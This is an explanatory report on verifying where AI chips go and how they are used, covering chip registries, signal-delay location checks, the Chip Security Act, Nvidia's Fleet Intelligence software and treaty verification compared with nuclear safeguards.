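A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory until someone scraps it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 technical and administrative controls on AI hardware and compares a registry to the accounts states keep of nuclear material. Ansari thinks building one would take engineering work but no new research. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so almost all entries would start at a small number of sites.

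If the registry had existed when the hospital group in Bangkok ordered its 32 chips, each seller would have reported the serial numbers of the chips it handed over, and each buyer would have confirmed them. If the distributor had reported 32 chips and the hospital group had confirmed only 24, officials would have known which eight to look for. Most innocent explanations for mismatched reports in chemical trade, such as different thresholds or ways of measuring a mixture, would not apply to numbered chips. Paired reports would also expose a seller who named a real company that had never ordered anything, provided that officials asked the company directly.

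Like other paired declarations, the registry would miss a buyer and seller who lied together, or a secret resale after delivery. It would also depend on reports from foreign resellers, which Avellar and Grunewald doubt every government would require. An owner could claim that a missing chip had failed and been scrapped, but frequent claims would be hard to believe. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would scrap about 450 a year, so a report of 5,000 would need explaining.

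Officials could check the entries without travelling. Under one of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals, BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. If half of a company's chips were gone, five requests would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS could lend the owner replacements in the meantime. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Removing a chip may be more disruptive in the newest systems, where several share a board.

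### Measuring location by signal delay

Location verification means confirming where a chip is after its sale, by technical or physical means. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens the idea to Apple's Find My function for lost phones. The leading proposal for chips doesn't use satellite positioning, which Ansari considers easier to fake. It measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

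1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how much time has passed.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature confirms which chip answered, as long as no other device has the key.

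Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal had on average 2.5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is at most

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

from the server. Some connections are faster than fibre, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. The limit that holds for any connection is therefore

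300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km.

The chip is usually much closer than this, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the circle too large, never too small, so a fast answer proves that the chip is nearby. A slow answer proves very little, since the chip could be far away or just have a poor connection.

Johor is next to Singapore, while Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal from Singapore would take 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. Hanoi is a harder case because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A circle with a 500-km radius around a server in Hanoi includes the Chinese city of Nanning. Officials would need a much faster response or several servers, since the chip must lie inside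 all of their circles.

The method depends on the chip's private key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls key extraction the main security problem, because someone who had the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The landmark servers must also be trustworthy, since whoever controls one can falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald add that people could manipulate the network between the server and the chip. They recommend placing many servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site.

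A location check works only when a chip is switched on and connected. If Megaspeed's missing Blackwells were in a warehouse, as an Nvidia official suggested, a check could not have distinguished them from smuggled chips kept offline. A deadline for connecting new chips would help, because officials could then ask to see any that had missed it. But a check on a server in Johor would give the same result whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Location checks can therefore help enforce the rules on where chips may go, but not the limit on renting them to Chinese companies.

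### Combining remote checks with visits

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that they think could be in use within about a year. They rate how well each would detect violations by resellers, companies using fronts and buyers with state backing.

| Method | What it checks | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Forged papers; resale abroad |
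| On-site inspections | Location | High | Cost; staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | Medium | Faked footage |
| Video walkthroughs | Location | Medium | Faked footage |
| Random return requests | Location | High | Needs a registry and secure storage |
| Signal delay | Location | High | Misses chips in transit or storage |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks | User | Medium | Incomplete ownership data |
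| Audits of those checks | User | Medium | Exporters may leave out customers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Front companies |
| Audits of computing power supplied | Use | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

Under the layered scheme, signal delay would provide a continuous check and video a periodic one. Inspectors would visit when a shipment was especially risky or something looked wrong. This would suit an agency with about a dozen officers abroad, because most chips would never need a visit.

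The scheme includes precautions against faked video. Each fixed camera would carry a digital certificate that identifies it and would stand in view of another camera, so that anyone tampering with one would appear on the other. In a walkthrough, an employee would carry the camera while the auditor gave unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Because real-time AI video is now a serious threat, the paper also suggests laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items. Anyone faking the video would then have to deceive both kinds of sensor at once.

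For in-person visits, the paper draws on the Super Micro indictment, which alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore get the names and credentials of the company's representatives beforehand.

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. "High" is supposed to mean that even a state-backed buyer would find a method difficult to evade. That seems generous for signal delay, since the paper describes several ways around it and Ansari thinks a strongly tamper-resistant version still needs research. The rating is fair against a reseller with a warehouse and a forged certificate, the kind of opponent in most known smuggling cases.

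Only the last method in the table measures how much computing power each customer gets. A cloud provider would report every customer's total number of operations twice a year. The paper predates the November 2026 rule on remote access and treats limits on cloud services as a future possibility. The rule's threshold applies to capacity rather than operations, so an auditor would only need to count the chips each customer can use. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This could reveal a developer that splits its work among unrelated providers.

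Accredited auditors would do much of this work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even that to close the gap between the agency's resources and its tasks.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters show that their chips have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that this was the last approval the negotiators needed. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the defence bill, but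 it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to any tracking by signal, although it is often described as a tracking law. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the text, Rehman (2026) counts about four kinds of mechanism the department can choose from, including periodic audits or inventories and location checks by signal. ZDNet Korea adds that existing business security practices can count, and that the commerce secretary may waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. According to Eastland, the version going into the defence bill still offers a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

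Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. These reports may be as useful as the technology, because many smuggling cases began with a tip or a compliance department's suspicions.

Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. The Super Micro allegations support this objection. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own regulations without another vote in Congress.

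The defence bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. If these provisions become law, they may settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority over foreign data centres.

### Nvidia's software

The chip industry's main trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

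On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg counted in Megaspeed's imports alone.

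Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on power, temperature and faults to Nvidia. On the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, the program can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The H100 and H200, the chips in most known smuggling cases, lack that feature, so the software offers weaker proof for them.

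TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would verify location during audits. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company is developing a method based on communication delays to Nvidia's servers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has also not announced penalties for customers that refuse to install the software.

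Smugglers will not install the software, so it would be most useful combined with a sales registry, which would let officials see which chips had never sent a report. Nvidia would need its partners' sales records for this as well as its own.

### Objections to tracking

Nvidia's strongest public objection is to outside control of its chips. In August 2025 the company said that its chips do not have "kill switches" and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Hackers could exploit a switch designed to let the US government turn off chips, for example to shut down a hospital's servers.

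Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that a location check doesn't require this, since the chip only has to sign a number. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) confirms that the act would reveal where chips are without letting anyone disable them. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Foreign buyers could reasonably suspect that accepting location checks now will make it harder to refuse an off-switch later.

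Measuring signal delay intrudes less on customers' privacy than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software does. The measurement reveals roughly where a chip is, while the software also records how heavily the customer uses the chip, which could interest a competitor. Nvidia has published the software's code so that customers can see what data it gathers. A government that cares only about location could ask for much less.

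The estimated costs are low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' internal software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates a total below $1 million over several years, although both papers cite the same earlier study. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 44 H100 servers at the price in the Earthmade order. Infobae reports that a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, also found signal checks to be the cheapest of the act's options.

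Customers would also face burdens such as extra paperwork and delays, but honest buyers may well prefer tracking to a ban on their whole country. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a sales executive at an American server company with a Malaysian hub complained to Martin (2026) that the new US rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but said the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

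Chinese distrust is harder to answer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Beijing's opinion matters little for chips that the United States doesn't want China to have, but tracking could discourage Chinese companies from buying the chips they are allowed to have. A treaty would be impossible unless China believed that Nvidia had kept no copy of the keys and no hidden means of control. Some researchers propose security processors with published designs that both governments could examine. Inspectors would still need to check that the manufactured processors matched those designs.

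### From export controls to a treaty

Export control agencies mostly try to catch companies. Scher and Thiergart consider an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development, in which each suspects the other's government of cheating. This is a harder problem because a government has laboratories that can take chips apart and can order its companies to cooperate.

Scher and Thiergart would start by finding the chips. Inspectors could do this now by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Remote checks would be less intrusive but would need chips that better resist tampering. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, partly because only a few factories make the chips, while a state could split a large training run among many small sites.

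The next step is to check what the chips have been doing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days it has

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

available. If inspectors can account for 6.5 million of them, 700,000 remain. At 40 per cent of the H100's top speed, that is enough for about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly a third of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. Under a treaty that limited training runs to 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, this site could not have broken the rule that month. Ten such sites working together could have.

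Verifying how chips were used is also difficult. An operator could declare what its chips did, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both governments trust, but no such data centre exists. Another method uses software to detect AI training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who try to disguise their work.

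*Verifying International Agreements on AI: Six Layers of Verification* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one layer could still be caught by the others. Avellar and Grunewald apply the same principle to export controls, but consider only tools that could be ready in a year.

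Ansari's review suggests why the treaty proposals can't do the same. The tools governments could use today, such as billing records, inspections and export licences, mostly provide monitoring or administrative control. The tools a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant counter of operations inside the chip, are still at the research stage. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a secure processor added to existing chips, which they think engineers could build and test in less than two years. This design would avoid the wait for a new generation of chips, but would require fitting the processor to millions of existing ones.

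Scher and Thiergart stress that, until then, inspectors can make up for much of the missing technology if governments give them enough access. The difficulty is therefore at least as political as it is technical.

### Comparing chips with earlier cases

| | Nuclear material | Iraq's dual-use imports | AI chips | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Few states enrich uranium or separate plutonium | More than 200 foreign suppliers of major items | Few designers and advanced factories | Many cloud companies and resellers |
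| Ease of identification | High: radiation and chemical traces | Low: the same equipment makes vaccines or weapons | High for a running chip with a secure key; lower for one in a box | Low: mostly the provider's own records |
| Inspection rights | Safeguards agreements, wider under an Additional Protocol | Anywhere, without notice, from 1991 to 1998 | No treaty; American visits with local consent | No treaty; audits if the contract allows them |
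| Can someone use it without possessing it? | No, for making a weapon | Rarely | Yes, over a network | Yes, always |

Of the methods used to control nuclear material, control at the source is the one that best suits chips. Inspectors using a chip registry would have a few factories to monitor, whereas UN inspectors in Iraq had to identify hundreds of suppliers from crates and bank records. Chips are also easier to account for than uranium because they can be tracked individually, while uranium comes as powder, gas and scrap that inspectors have to weigh and sample.

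The UN used transaction numbers for Iraq's imports and presumed that any undeclared item was meant for a banned purpose. Both practices would work well for chips. A law could let officials presume that a registered chip has been diverted if its owner can't produce it or explain its loss. Officials would then not have to prove where the chip went, which they have struggled to do in the Megaspeed case.

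AI chips offer no equivalent to the physical evidence that nuclear inspectors rely on. Laboratories can detect uranium particles long after someone has moved the uranium, but a chip that trained a banned model last month looks the same as one that ranked videos. Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material a bomb requires, because physics sets the amount. The computing power needed for a given AI model falls as programmers find better methods, so a treaty would have to keep revising its limits.

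Inspectors will not have the rights they had in Iraq either, since those followed the country's military defeat. Malaysia or China would have to agree to inspections, probably in return for something such as easier access to chips.

The biggest obstacle is remote use, the last row of the table. A state had to possess plutonium to build a bomb with it, so inspectors who accounted for all of it had largely done their job. But inspectors could find every AI chip in its registered place while a barred customer used thousands of them from another country. A treaty would therefore also have to require cloud companies to declare their customers. There are far more cloud companies than chip factories, and a customer's identity is much easier to fake than a chip's signature.

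### Chips already sold and chips made in China

A registry that began next year would have no record of the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably taken to China. It could include chips that companies bought legally if sellers handed over old records and owners declared what they still had. Honest owners might need an incentive, and Nvidia could offer one by selling new chips and repairs only to customers who had declared their old ones.

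Most of the smuggled chips will keep working, because at a failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year, only about 2 per cent would break in five years. But they will matter less as data centres elsewhere install faster ones. Epoch AI's central estimate put them at about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If world capacity doubled every year, they would make up less than half a per cent three years later. These chips are therefore a bigger problem for a treaty that starts soon, or for one that tries to control small military projects.

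Chinese-made chips are a growing problem because an American registry could not include them without China's help. US law can require Nvidia, but not Huawei, to put a key in every chip. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on the present concentration of chipmaking, which may not last until the controls are developed.

Other governments could learn something about Chinese chip production without China's consent. Satellites can show the construction of a new chip factory, and electricity data can help confirm that an old one has closed. But inspectors would need access to a working factory and its sales records to learn how many AI chips it makes and who receives them.

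China is unlikely to grant such access unless the United States does the same. American chemical companies already admit international inspectors to their plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies would probably resist more strongly, because a data centre may hold a model that cost billions of dollars to develop and that a thief could copy in hours. An agreement limited to counting chips would be easier to accept, since inspectors could read serial numbers and test the chips' keys without seeing what the chips were running.
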